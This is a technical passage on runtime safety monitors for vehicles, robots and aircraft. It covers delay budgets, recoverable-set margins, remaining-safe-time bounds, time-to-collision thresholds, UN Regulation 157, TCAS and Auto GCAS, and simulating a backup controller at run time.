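The safety argument has to hold in every cycle, so the delay budget should not be based on the average, especially when a few cycles are far slower than the rest, as in the timings of Jäger and colleagues. If the designer of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s budgets 0.4 seconds and the true delay is 0.5 seconds, the vehicle starts braking 15.8 m from the wall and hits it at almost 4 m/s.

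High percentiles of decision time are better than averages, but some decisions will still be slower. Huang and colleagues use the 95th percentile, which one decision in twenty exceeds. At ten decisions per second, that is one every two seconds. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark for AI hardware in vehicles, uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks, a compromise between catching rare delays and keeping the test short enough to run within about a day. At the same rate, one decision every 100 seconds would still be slower. That percentile is suitable for comparing chips, but a vehicle that drives for hours needs a firmer bound.

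If the software's worst-case run time can't be proven, the designer can set a deadline and make the backup take over whenever the task policy's action or the monitor's output arrives late. The lead time then includes this deadline, and a slow cycle causes a needless handover instead of a collision. This works only if the backup is simple code with a known run time and doesn't wait for the same slow perception model.

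### Shrinking the set or predicting the state

One way to build the lead time into the handover condition is to raise the fixed threshold on *h* so that it covers the total delay instead of one decision period. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as shrinking the recoverable set. A vehicle that never exceeds 20 m/s can lose almost 14 m of margin in half a second, so the backup takes over when *h* falls to 14 m. At 2 m/s, the backup therefore brakes about 14 m from the wall, although just over 2 m would be enough.

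The monitor can instead predict the state when the backup takes effect and check whether that state is recoverable, because the commands that will act during the delay have already passed through it. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 10 m/s and the task policy is already braking gently, at 3 m/s². After half a second the vehicle will have covered 4.6 m and slowed to 8.5 m/s, so it needs 11.85 m in total to stop. A rule that assumes the worst action would require 17.35 m, so it would take control unnecessarily when the available distance is between those two figures.

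According to *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021), a safety rule designed for a system without delay still works with delay if the controller applies it to the predicted state. The prediction always has some error, which usually grows with the delay. If the designer can bound this error, adding a matching margin to the rule restores the safety guarantee. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) also covers errors in the assumed delay. The example of the vehicle with the 0.4-second budget shows that these errors matter just as much.

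Assuming a constant worst-case delay is safe but can make the system clumsy. In the simulations of *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving*, it made the car swing well away from its planned line before returning safely, while a delay bound estimated for the current situation let the controller respond faster. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) estimates the delay itself during operation, so the margin needs to cover only the largest possible estimation error. This helps if the delay changes slowly, but a sudden software stall gives the estimator no time to adapt.

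To shrink the set, the designer has to know only how fast the state can change, and the monitor doesn't need the task policy's commands. The lost performance hardly matters if the system is slow or the delay is short. With half a second of delay at varying speeds, prediction is clearly better, as long as the designer keeps a margin for prediction error. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot used prediction this way. It needed extra periods of look-ahead on real pavements, probably to cover delays and wheel slip missing from the model.

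Both methods depend on a model of how the system moves, and a good one is rarely available for robot arms that grasp and drop objects. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the lead time by experiment. It saves the complete state of a simulated robot and its learned policy every 8 or 10 steps, restarts several times from each saved state, and tries each available intervention. The *recoverability horizon* is the last saved state from which a cautious estimate of the success rate still reaches 50%, and an alarm after that point comes too late, however accurate it is.

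The horizon depends heavily on the backup. Of 66 failed runs of one policy, 14 had a state that was recoverable if the policy continued from it. Adding a scripted recovery as a second option (pause, let go of the object, pull back, try again) raised the number to 34. With only these two interventions available, no alarm would have helped the other 32. A 50% chance of finishing a task is also a much weaker standard than keeping a vehicle off a wall forever, so these horizons are closer to an upper limit on the lead time a monitor can use than to a safe threshold.

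### From distance to remaining time

A delay budget is in seconds, but a margin of 10 m may last for minutes or for a third of a second. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) presents a method for converting a distance margin into a time margin without simulating the system during operation.

Malik considers a controller that must regularly replace its control law, each time with a new proof of safety. Suppose computing and verifying the next law takes 20 milliseconds, but the current proof remains valid for only 19. A monitor that checks only whether the proof is currently valid would not act, and the new law would be ready a millisecond after the proof expires.

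The starting point is a barrier function *h* that stays above a threshold *h*ₘᵢₙ on the safe states. Before operation, the designer finds a function α, always positive, that limits how fast *h* can fall under the current law:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

The remaining safe time is then at least

Φ = ∫ d*s*/α(*s*), with *s* running from *h*ₘᵢₙ to the present value of *h*.

By the chain rule, Φ changes at the rate (d*h*/d*t*)/α(*h*), which is never below −1. So Φ falls by at most one second for each second that passes, and a system with Φ = 0.3 stays safe for at least 0.3 seconds.

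In the wall example, a vehicle that drives at no more than 20 m/s loses at most 28 m of margin per second. With α = 28, a margin of 10 m gives Φ = 10/28, or about 0.36 seconds. This is close to the actual time at top speed, but at 2 m/s the margin would last 1.9 seconds. The bound is loose at low speed because α depends only on *h*, so it has to cover the fastest vehicle with that margin.

During operation, the monitor compares Φ with two thresholds. Here *L* is the worst-case time from requesting a new control law to using it, and Δ*t* is the decision period.

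- At Φ ≤ *L* + 2Δ*t*, the system requests a new control law.
- At Φ ≤ Δ*t*, the fallback takes over permanently.

The monitor may detect the first crossing up to one period late, but more than *L* + Δ*t* will remain. By Malik's first theorem, the old law then has more than Δ*t* left when the new one arrives, enough to reach the next check. With a latency of 20 milliseconds and a period of 5, the monitor requests a new law when 30 milliseconds remain and engages the fallback when 5 remain. The system that had 19 milliseconds left would have requested a new law long before.

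The second theorem says that the system always stays within the safe set of whichever control law is active. It relies on several assumptions:

- The latency has a known upper limit, and the checks happen at regular intervals.
- The old law stays unchanged until the new one is ready, and the state doesn't jump at the handover.
- The system accepts a new law only after verifying it independently, and only if its Φ is larger than Δ*t* by a set margin.
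- The fallback keeps the system safe for ever from every state in which it might have to take over. The designer has to prove this in advance.
- Switching to the fallback takes no time.

The last assumption is a serious one for physical systems. The vehicle's brakes need 0.25 seconds to build up, 50 times as long as the 5-millisecond threshold at which the fallback engages. A designer can raise both thresholds by the build-up time, or include the build-up when working out which states the fallback can handle. Malik's own benchmark similarly includes a 0.18-second reaction time in the safe distance.

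In the benchmark, a vehicle follows another at up to 20 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s² and acceleration of 2 m/s². The safe distance is 5.55 m, and *h* is the gap beyond it. Malik assumes that the closing speed never exceeds √(16 + 16*h*), so the vehicle takes at least Φ = (√(16 + 16*h*) − 4)/8 seconds to reach the safe distance. At *h* = 10 m, Φ is 1.16 seconds.

A follower right at this limit has to reduce its closing speed by 8 m/s every second to stay below it, but it can brake at only 6 m/s². Malik writes that the offline design enforces the limit, but the brakes are too weak to do so from every state the limit allows. This doesn't invalidate the method, though the benchmark needs a tighter limit and gives shorter remaining times than it should be trusted for.

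Malik compared five rules for requesting a new law, with latencies between 10 and 100 milliseconds. Two rules that waited until the gap had shrunk to a fixed distance failed in every setting, and *h* fell to −12.45 m and −8.05 m. Requests at fixed intervals were safe but mostly unnecessary. Malik's rule and a rule that simulated the vehicles' motion in every cycle both kept *h* at 0.44 m or more. On a small processor, the median time per check was 121 microseconds for the simulation and 2 for Malik's formula. The formula's worst case is probably close to its median because it is short and has a fixed number of steps.

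The speed advantage is convincing. The safety result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Malik's rule requested new laws in only two of the five settings and the fallback never engaged. Readers have to rely on the proof for the thresholds.

### Acting on old observations

Larsen and Zimmermann report that delays in sensing and delays in acting are equivalent, a result they credit to Martin Fränzle and co-authors. In both cases, the controller has to commit to an action before it knows the state in which the action will take effect.

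*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), which Fränzle also co-authored, builds this into a *shield*, a monitor that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. The method starts with a *safety game* on a graph of states. In each round, the environment makes its worst move and the controller responds. Solving the game gives, for every state, all the actions after which the controller can still avoid unsafe states forever.

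If observations arrive δ steps late, the shield has only an old state and the δ actions taken since then. An action counts as safe only if it is safe in every state the system could now be in. Treating each combination of old state and pending actions as a new state would make the graph grow exponentially with the delay. The algorithm instead increases the delay one step at a time. After each step it deletes the states from which the controller can no longer guarantee safety, since a longer delay can't make them safe again.

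To measure how much delay worsens results, the team used a grid on which a robot collects treasure while a child chases it. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each for one of two ways of choosing the replacement action; the other gave similar results.

| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
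| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The shield keeps the robot further from the child's last known position as the delay grows, so the robot collects 37% less treasure with a three-step delay. The team also ran shields in a driving simulator, with a reckless driving program at a junction and at a pedestrian crossing. Longer delays made the shield brake earlier, and there were no collisions. At the pedestrian crossing, the shield sometimes found no safe action because of rounding in the model, but the car never broke the safety rule.

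These models are coarse, with time steps of half a second and car positions in steps of 2 m. Even so, computing the shield for the junction took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. The method is practical for a few variables and short delays, but computation time would grow quickly with a finer model.

Making a delay more predictable can help more than shortening it. Larsen and Zimmermann give the example of a conveyor belt on which a piston must kick a box when it arrives. The system has to schedule the kick 13 or 22 seconds ahead. If the box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, it is certain to be at the piston between 20 and 24 seconds after it reaches the drill. A kick scheduled 22 seconds ahead when the box reaches the drill therefore always works. If the time per station varies from 6 to 10 seconds, there is no moment when the box is certain to be at the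 piston, so no strategy is guaranteed to work.

### How often to check

A shorter decision period reduces the waiting time but leaves the monitor less time to compute. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) divides states into four levels of risk: safer, safe, unsafe and bad. The backup takes over at "safe", and the period must ensure that the system never reaches "bad", even between checks.

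For one vehicle following another, the levels come from a published safe-distance formula called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. With a stationary vehicle ahead, the calculation is the same as in the wall example, with the reaction time in place of the total delay. The levels end at the safe distances for one, two and three periods of reaction time. At 10 m/s, with a period of 0.1 seconds and no other delay, these are 11.4 m, 12.9 m and 14.3 m from the wall. Each band is as wide as the margin the vehicle can lose in one period, so the vehicle can't skip a band between checks. A vehicle in the "safer" zone can misjudge its distance for two periods in a row before it violates the formula.

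Nigam and Talcott give three definitions of an adequate period, from the strictest to the weakest:

- **One-transition adequacy:** the risk level changes at most once between two checks.
- **One-level adequacy:** if two successive checks find the same level, the system has visited at most a neighbouring level in between. If they find different levels, it has visited only those two.
- **Bad-adequacy:** if neither check finds "bad" or "unsafe", the system has not been in "bad" in between.

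The weakest definition, bad-adequacy, is enough for safety if the designer also forbids "unsafe" at every check, which gives up one band of distance as a buffer. It is also much easier to prove. The verification software searches all possible situations for a counterexample. For a period of 0.1 seconds, it proved bad-adequacy for a pedestrian crossing in under three minutes in each of four variants, while one-level adequacy failed in two of them.

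For car following on a motorway, the proofs with the safe-distance formula succeeded only if the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s². For limits of 5 and 8 m/s², the software found neither a proof nor a counterexample within an hour. It therefore remains open whether ten checks per second are enough in an emergency stop.

### When the backup is a person

Some cars drive themselves until they reach the limit of their abilities, then ask the driver to take over. The driver's response takes far longer than all the technical delays combined. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It measures *takeover time* from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

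The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the mean for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. At 10 m/s, a vehicle covers 27 m in 2.72 seconds and almost 200 m in 19.79 seconds.

The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a *time budget*, the time between the request and the hazard, is too short for many people if it is based on the mean. The review identifies 23 factors that affect takeover time, including traffic, age, warning signals and what the driver was doing. The driver also needs time after the first input to steer or brake. Studies that tested time budgets recommend 5 to 15 seconds. From these studies, the review calculates an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover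 time of 2.65 seconds.

Asking earlier also has a drawback, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested this trade-off with 57 drivers in a simulator at 100 km/h, using a time budget of 7 seconds, a common choice in research. In denser traffic, the drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds after the driver had regained control worked best, so the paper proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer of this size. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds in its system on public roads, which would be enough for the average driver's takeover time plus this buffer, but not for the slowest driver's.

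A person's takeover time has no worst case that a designer can plan for, because a driver may fall asleep or a pilot may lose consciousness, as the F-16 pilot did. If safety depends on the handover, the vehicle needs an automatic backup as well, with its own lead time, which starts braking if nobody has responded by the last moment at which braking still works.

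## Triggers based on time to violation and time to collision

*Time to collision* is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, both of which are easy to measure. A vehicle 20 m from a wall and approaching it at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Traffic researchers have used this measure since the 1970s.

The same division works for any margin *h* that is positive while the constraint holds and zero when it breaks. The *time to violation* is the margin divided by its rate of fall:

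*h* / (−d*h*/d*t*).

If the margin is steady or growing, the time is infinite.

The time margin has to be calculated for the right constraint. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, calculate the time until a car leaves its lane by taking half the lane width, subtracting the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and dividing by its sideways speed. For a car 0.6 m off the middle of a 3.5 m lane and drifting outward at 0.5 m/s, the centre of the car crosses the line after 2.3 seconds. If the car is 1.8 m wide, its wheels reach the line after only 0.5 seconds.

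### Four answers for one state

Dividing by the present rate assumes that the rate won't change. For time to collision, this means constant speeds. Other assumptions give other times, and some describe the danger better. This table shows four of them for the vehicle 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s:

| Event | Vehicle keeps its speed | Vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| It touches the wall | 2.0 s | 1.7 s |
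| Braking can no longer stop it in time | 1.0 s | 0.67 s |

The upper left entry is the time to collision. The right-hand column assumes the task policy takes its worst action. The lower row gives the time left in which the backup can still take over successfully, which is the time that matters for a handover. It uses the margin for the recoverable set, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), which is 10 m here. At constant speed, *h* shrinks by 10 m per second, so the backup must take over within one second.

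Time to collision is a forecast and can overestimate the time left, whereas Malik's remaining safe time is a guaranteed minimum. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, a thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, adopts an existing classification of such forecasts. A *nominal* forecast extends the present motion along a single path, a *worst-case* forecast allows for every manoeuvre within a range, and a *probabilistic* forecast assigns a weight to each possible path. Time to collision is nominal, so it takes little compute but is unreliable when the motion changes quickly. According to the thesis, probabilistic forecasts may take too long to compute in flight.

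### The threshold has to grow with speed

A monitor that uses time to collision needs a threshold, and the stopping distance determines it. If the vehicle keeps its speed *v* during the total delay *T* and then brakes at *b*, it stops in time if

*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*).

Dividing both sides by *v* turns the distance into a time to collision:

*d*/*v* ≥ *T* + *v*/(2*b*).

The backup has to take over when the time to collision falls to *T* + *v*/(2*b*), where *T* is the delay, *v* the speed and *b* the braking deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², this is 1.5 seconds at 10 m/s and 2.5 seconds at 20 m/s. Switching when the time left before the backup must brake falls to *T* gives the same rule, because at constant speed that time is *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle.

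A fixed threshold is right at only one speed. The next table shows what happens if the monitor always hands over at 1.5 seconds:

| Speed | Threshold needed | Gap at handover | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.0 s | 7.5 m | 5 m | stops 2.5 m from the wall |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 15 m | 15 m | stops at the wall |
| 15 m/s | 2.0 s | 22.5 m | 30 m | hits the wall at 8.7 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 30 m | 50 m | hits the wall at 14.1 m/s |

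At 20 m/s the vehicle covers 10 m during the delay and has 20 m left to brake. It hits the wall at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), with half its initial kinetic energy. A test drive at 10 m/s or less would not reveal the problem.

A designer could instead fix the threshold at the value for the top speed. A vehicle that never exceeds 20 m/s would always hand over at 2.5 seconds. This is safe at constant speed. But at 5 m/s the backup starts braking 12.5 m from the wall, although 5 m would be enough, so the task policy can no longer park or dock at a normal pace.

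These thresholds assume that the vehicle doesn't accelerate during the delay. If the task policy may accelerate at 2 m/s² for the whole half second, the threshold becomes 0.7 + *v*/10 + 0.35/*v* seconds, which is 1.74 seconds at 10 m/s and 2.72 seconds at 20 m/s. The 0.35/*v* term becomes large at walking pace and below, because a slow vehicle can gain a lot of speed relative to its current speed. At 0.1 m/s the threshold is 4.2 seconds, although the corresponding distance is only 42 cm. The distance form of the rule avoids this problem and has no disadvantage if the monitor already has *d* and *v*.

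### The same formula in a vehicle regulation

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do to win approval for driving itself within its lane. One clause concerns another car that cuts in front at a lower speed. The automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

*v*ᵣₑₗ/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v*ᵣₑₗ is the closing speed. This is the threshold derived above, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. A car that cuts in 10 m/s slower than the automated car must therefore be more than 1.18 seconds (11.8 m) ahead for the clause to apply. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the limit is 2.02 seconds, or 40 m.

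For the formula to be valid, the clause requires the other car to hold its speed, since otherwise the closing speed would change during the braking. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the reference point, when its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The automated car can use that time to recognise the movement, so the 0.35 seconds presumably don't have to cover the whole delay.

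The regulation defines when a crash counts as the system's failure, but doesn't specify when the system should hand over or brake. For a car that cuts in right at the limit, though, the definition nearly determines when to brake, because the system has 0.35 seconds before it must be braking at the full 6 m/s². The vehicle in the wall example would fail because it needs 1.5 seconds at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and the regulation allows 1.18.

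This text, the 01 series of amendments, has been in force since January 2023. *UN R157* (GlobalAutoRegs) lists four supplements adopted up to June 2025, covering data recording, electromagnetic interference, references to other regulations and lane changes. The cut-in formula does not appear in their descriptions.

### Time thresholds in aircraft

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed and makes a similar calculation for the difference in altitude. If both times are short enough, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. The time threshold for this instruction rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. The threshold is this long because an airliner needs time to change altitude and because the backup is usually a pilot, who should respond within about 5 seconds according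 to certification guidance. On some aircraft the autopilot can carry out the instruction.

Its designated successor, ACAS X, replaces the fixed time thresholds with tables of penalties. Engineers first build a probabilistic model of how both aircraft might move. They assign a very high penalty to a near-collision and lower penalties to alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer then works backwards from the possible outcomes to find the expected penalty for each instruction in each situation. In flight, the system looks up these penalties, weights them by its uncertainty about the true situation, and issues the instruction with the lowest total. The time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation is still one of the variables in the table, but the optimisation determines how urgent a given time is for a given height difference and climb rate. Both systems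 alert a pilot, so neither performs a handover in the strict sense.

Auto GCAS, the ground collision avoidance system on the F-16, triggers on the *time available*, which is the time left before a recovery would no longer clear the terrain. Earlier systems used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle. An F-16 recovers by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g. At 250 m/s, it loses about 210 m during the pull-up from a 30-degree dive and about 750 m from a 60-degree dive, not counting the height lost during the roll.

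A trigger based on time to impact would also need a threshold that varies with the dive. The last chance to recover comes 1.7 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground on a straight path in the shallower dive, and 3.5 seconds before in the steeper one. The time available already accounts for the pull-up, so one fixed threshold works for both dives, just as a threshold of *T* on the time left for the backup works for the vehicle at any speed.

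*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests behind the 1.5-second limit, in which pilots flew at the ground until they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots also rated their anxiety at the start of each recovery, so the researchers could tell whether they had started earlier or later than intended. Lyons and colleagues call the resulting limit the *nuisance budget* and say it is the same for all aircraft because the recovery manoeuvre already accounts for differences in performance. That is plausible for trained fighter pilots, but the tests provide little evidence about how early a recovery would annoy other people.

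According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, well within the time budget. The magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time "from impact", which can't be literally right, because an aircraft that close to the ground in the 30-degree dive can no longer recover.

The narrow window was meant to avoid nuisance warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blame these warnings for the failure of earlier technology. Pilots learned to ignore them or switched the systems off, and flying into the ground remained the US Air Force's main cause of aircraft losses. The 15 test pilots interviewed by Lyons and colleagues trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms.

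The pilots also valued a display of two arrows that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues see a risk that a pilot in a dogfight could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. Any monitor that shows the controller it supervises how much time remains before it intervenes creates a similar risk.

### Equal speeds and tiny gaps

Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, one 2 m behind the other. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the monitor does not trigger the backup. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it 0.73 seconds later at a relative speed of 4.7 m/s. This happens even if the monitor triggers the backup the instant the front car starts to brake, assuming the usual 0.5-second delay before the rear car brakes at 5 m/s².

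The usual repair is to add a minimum distance that doesn't depend on closing speed. TCAS II does this by replacing the plain division *r*/*c*, where *r* is the distance and *c* the closing speed, with

(*r*² − *D*²)/(*rc*).

The distance *D* ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles, depending on altitude. For two aircraft 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 72 knots, the plain time to collision is 100 seconds. With *D* at 1.1 nautical miles, the modified time is 70 seconds. The modified time reaches zero when the distance between the aircraft falls to *D*, however slowly they are closing.

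UN Regulation No. 157 uses a minimum time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed rather than the closing speed. Up to 60 km/h, the required gap rises with speed from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, reaching 26.7 m at 60 km/h. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the automated car must restore it without harsh braking, unless there is an emergency.

A more thorough repair asks what would happen if the car in front braked as hard as it can. This is the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Nigam and Talcott used for their risk levels. In the version that Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, give, the required distance is

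*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*b*ₗ),

or zero if this is negative. Here *ρ* is the response time, *a* the worst acceleration during it, *b* the following car's comfortable braking, and *v*ₗ and *b*ₗ the lead car's speed and hardest braking. With both cars at 20 m/s, a lead car that can brake at 8 m/s² and the numbers from the wall example, the required distance is 29 m. A monitor that uses it would have intervened long before the gap shrank to 2 m.

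Eberhart and colleagues use the formula directly as a switching condition. The backup brakes when the distance is about to become too short, and the task policy regains control when the distance exceeds the minimum by some margin. They developed a formal logic for proving that this arrangement prevents collisions. But 29 m at 20 m/s is a time gap of almost 1.5 seconds, so in traffic where people routinely drive closer together, the backup would often intervene when no collision was imminent.

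### Noisy speeds and missing obstacles

Many sensors measure distance more accurately than speed. If a monitor calculates speed from two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, and each reading can be off by 0.1 m, the speed can be off by 2 m/s. For the vehicle 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the calculated time to collision can then vary between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds from one check to the next. At the same distance and a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, it can range from 8 seconds to infinity.

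One remedy is to use the inverse of time to collision, closing speed divided by gap, which Wang and Zhou call *looming*. It falls to zero when the gap stops closing, so small speed errors cause only small changes. In the slow case above, it varies between 0 and 0.125 per second. Comparing the gap with the required distance has the same advantage because it doesn't divide by a small number.

Neither form removes the error. If the speed reading stays 2 m/s too high, the vehicle at 10 m/s hands over 20.4 m from the wall instead of 15 m. If it stays 2 m/s too low, the backup takes over at 10.4 m and the vehicle hits the wall at 6.8 m/s. It is safer to use the highest speed consistent with the reading, which here moves the handover 5.4 m farther from the wall.

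Smoothing reduces the error but adds delay. An average over the last 0.4 seconds describes the speed about 0.2 seconds ago, and the delay budget should include that lag. Some designers instead require several consecutive alarms before handing over control. With checks every 0.1 seconds, waiting for a third alarm adds 0.2 seconds, or 4 m at 20 m/s. Wang and Zhou counted an approach only after four consecutive quarter-seconds of closing, which is sensible for analysing recordings but far too slow for a trigger.

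A monitor can also measure the wrong obstacle or none at all. In the same study, reviewers examined 323 recordings of cars rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the logged sensor data omitted the vehicle visible in the video, picked it up late or didn't match it. No time-to-collision threshold helps when the system doesn't register the obstacle. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a related weakness in the older ground proximity warning on the C-17 transport aircraft. The warning system measures only the distance straight down, so it can't detect a cliff ahead until the ground below begins to rise.

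One cautious fix is to assume a hazard where data is missing. For lane changes, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car that detects no vehicle approaching from behind to assume that one is approaching at the edge of its sensor range, travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A monitor for the wall could similarly assume an obstacle just beyond its sensor range.

### Braking changes the value

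Time to collision assumes constant speeds, but a recovery consists of changing them. Wang and Zhou give the resulting rate of change. For a vehicle that brakes at *b* towards a stationary obstacle, it is

−1 + *db*/*v*².

The time to collision therefore starts to rise only when the braking rate exceeds *v*²/*d*. Half that rate, *v*²/(2*d*), is enough to stop the vehicle in time. If the braking rate is between the two, the vehicle will avoid the collision even though the time to collision is still falling.

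If the vehicle is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s and already braking at 5 m/s², it will stop just at the wall. Its time to collision is 2 seconds at the start, 1 second when it has slowed to 10 m/s, and half a second at 5 m/s. Time to collision falls towards zero throughout this successful recovery, while the recoverable-set margin *h* stays constant. If the vehicle starts braking at 50 m instead, its time to collision falls from 2.5 to 2.0 seconds before it rises again.

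Wang and Zhou found that, on real roads, when a driver takes over while closing on a vehicle ahead, time to collision often reaches its lowest value after the switch. They collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance systems, and selected 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. Where the driver braked or had already begun to, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

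The 78.5% partly follows from the selection, since a gap that is already closing keeps closing until the braking takes effect. It doesn't show that the takeovers were late or made things worse, and Wang and Zhou point out that nobody knows what would have happened with the assistance still on. The value at the handover is usually not the worst of the episode, which matters for the design of a trigger. In 40% of the recordings that reviewers had labelled as rapid approaches, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

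The study also fitted a model of how drivers brake after taking over. For the same time to collision, the modelled driver brakes harder at higher speeds. With a stationary obstacle, doubling both the speed and the gap leaves the time to collision unchanged but raises the modelled braking by about 43%, while the braking needed to stop doubles. Drivers thus seem to adjust for speed in the right direction, although the model was fitted to 822 cases of following another car and may not hold for walls.

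Wang and Zhou then tested whether drivers intervene when the assistance lets the car approach faster than the modelled driver would. They do, but adding this measure only improved the prediction of takeovers from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would therefore make a weak trigger by itself.

The *required deceleration*, *v*²/(2*d*), or *v*²/(2(*d* − *vT*)) with the delay included, is a better quantity to watch during braking. It stays constant while the vehicle brakes at exactly the required rate and falls if the vehicle brakes harder. Handing over when it reaches the backup's braking limit is the same rule as the speed-dependent threshold. UN Regulation No. 157 also defines an imminent collision risk in terms of required deceleration, as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision.

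Even this rule can intervene needlessly if the task policy is already braking. A vehicle 14 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 1.4 seconds, below the 1.5-second threshold. But if the task policy is braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle will stop after 12.5 m. Predicting the state at the end of the delay, as in the lead-time calculation, avoids this handover.

Time to collision is also a poor signal for returning control, because it becomes infinite once the vehicle stops, even if the bumper is 1 cm from the wall. Wang and Zhou choose not to derive a braking trigger from their own curve. They argue that a trigger would require predicting how the two vehicles will move in each case and testing the resulting braking.

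## Predicting at run time whether the backup could still recover

A monitor can simulate the backup in every cycle to check whether it would still succeed, instead of storing the recoverable set. This requires a model that runs much faster than real time and a small set of states that the designer has already proved safe indefinitely. For the vehicle and the wall, this set contains every state in which the vehicle is stopped in front of the wall, because a stopped vehicle with its brakes on stays there.

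In each cycle, the monitor does the following:

1. Simulate one decision period with the action that the task policy proposes.
2. Simulate the backup from the resulting state, up to a maximum time called the *horizon*.
3. Check that the whole path satisfies the constraints and ends in the small safe set.
4. If it does, pass the proposed action on. If not, hand over to the backup now.

Suppose the vehicle is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the task policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the period is 0.1 seconds. Ignoring other delays, the vehicle will be 43 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s after one period. The simulated backup then needs about 4 seconds and 40.8 m to stop, which leaves 2.2 m, so the monitor lets the vehicle accelerate. At the next check, the simulated vehicle ends up 0.7 m beyond the wall, so the backup takes over and the vehicle stops 2.2 m from the wall, as the previous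 simulation predicted.

### Why a few seconds of simulation are enough

The simulation covers the time until the vehicle stops, and the proof for the small set covers all later time. In the next cycle, either a new path passes the check, or the backup takes over from a state on the last path that passed. The induction is the same as for a precomputed set, except that a simulated path replaces the lookup.

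The predicted path must end in the safe set. A monitor that checks only for a collision within the next two seconds would accept a vehicle 35 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s, because the braking vehicle covers only 30.4 m in that time. The vehicle would then be 4.6 m from the wall, still moving at 10.2 m/s, and would hit it at 7.6 m/s.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a check with a similar gap, for a 1/10-scale racing car. The monitor computes where the car could go over a short horizon under the task policy's command. A collision-avoiding controller takes over if that region touches an obstacle or the region an opponent could reach at its present speed and direction. The check works for any task policy, including neural networks. But even if the path is clear, the backup may be unable to recover at the end of the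 horizon. With a one-second horizon, the vehicle 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s would pass the check, although it can no longer stop in time.

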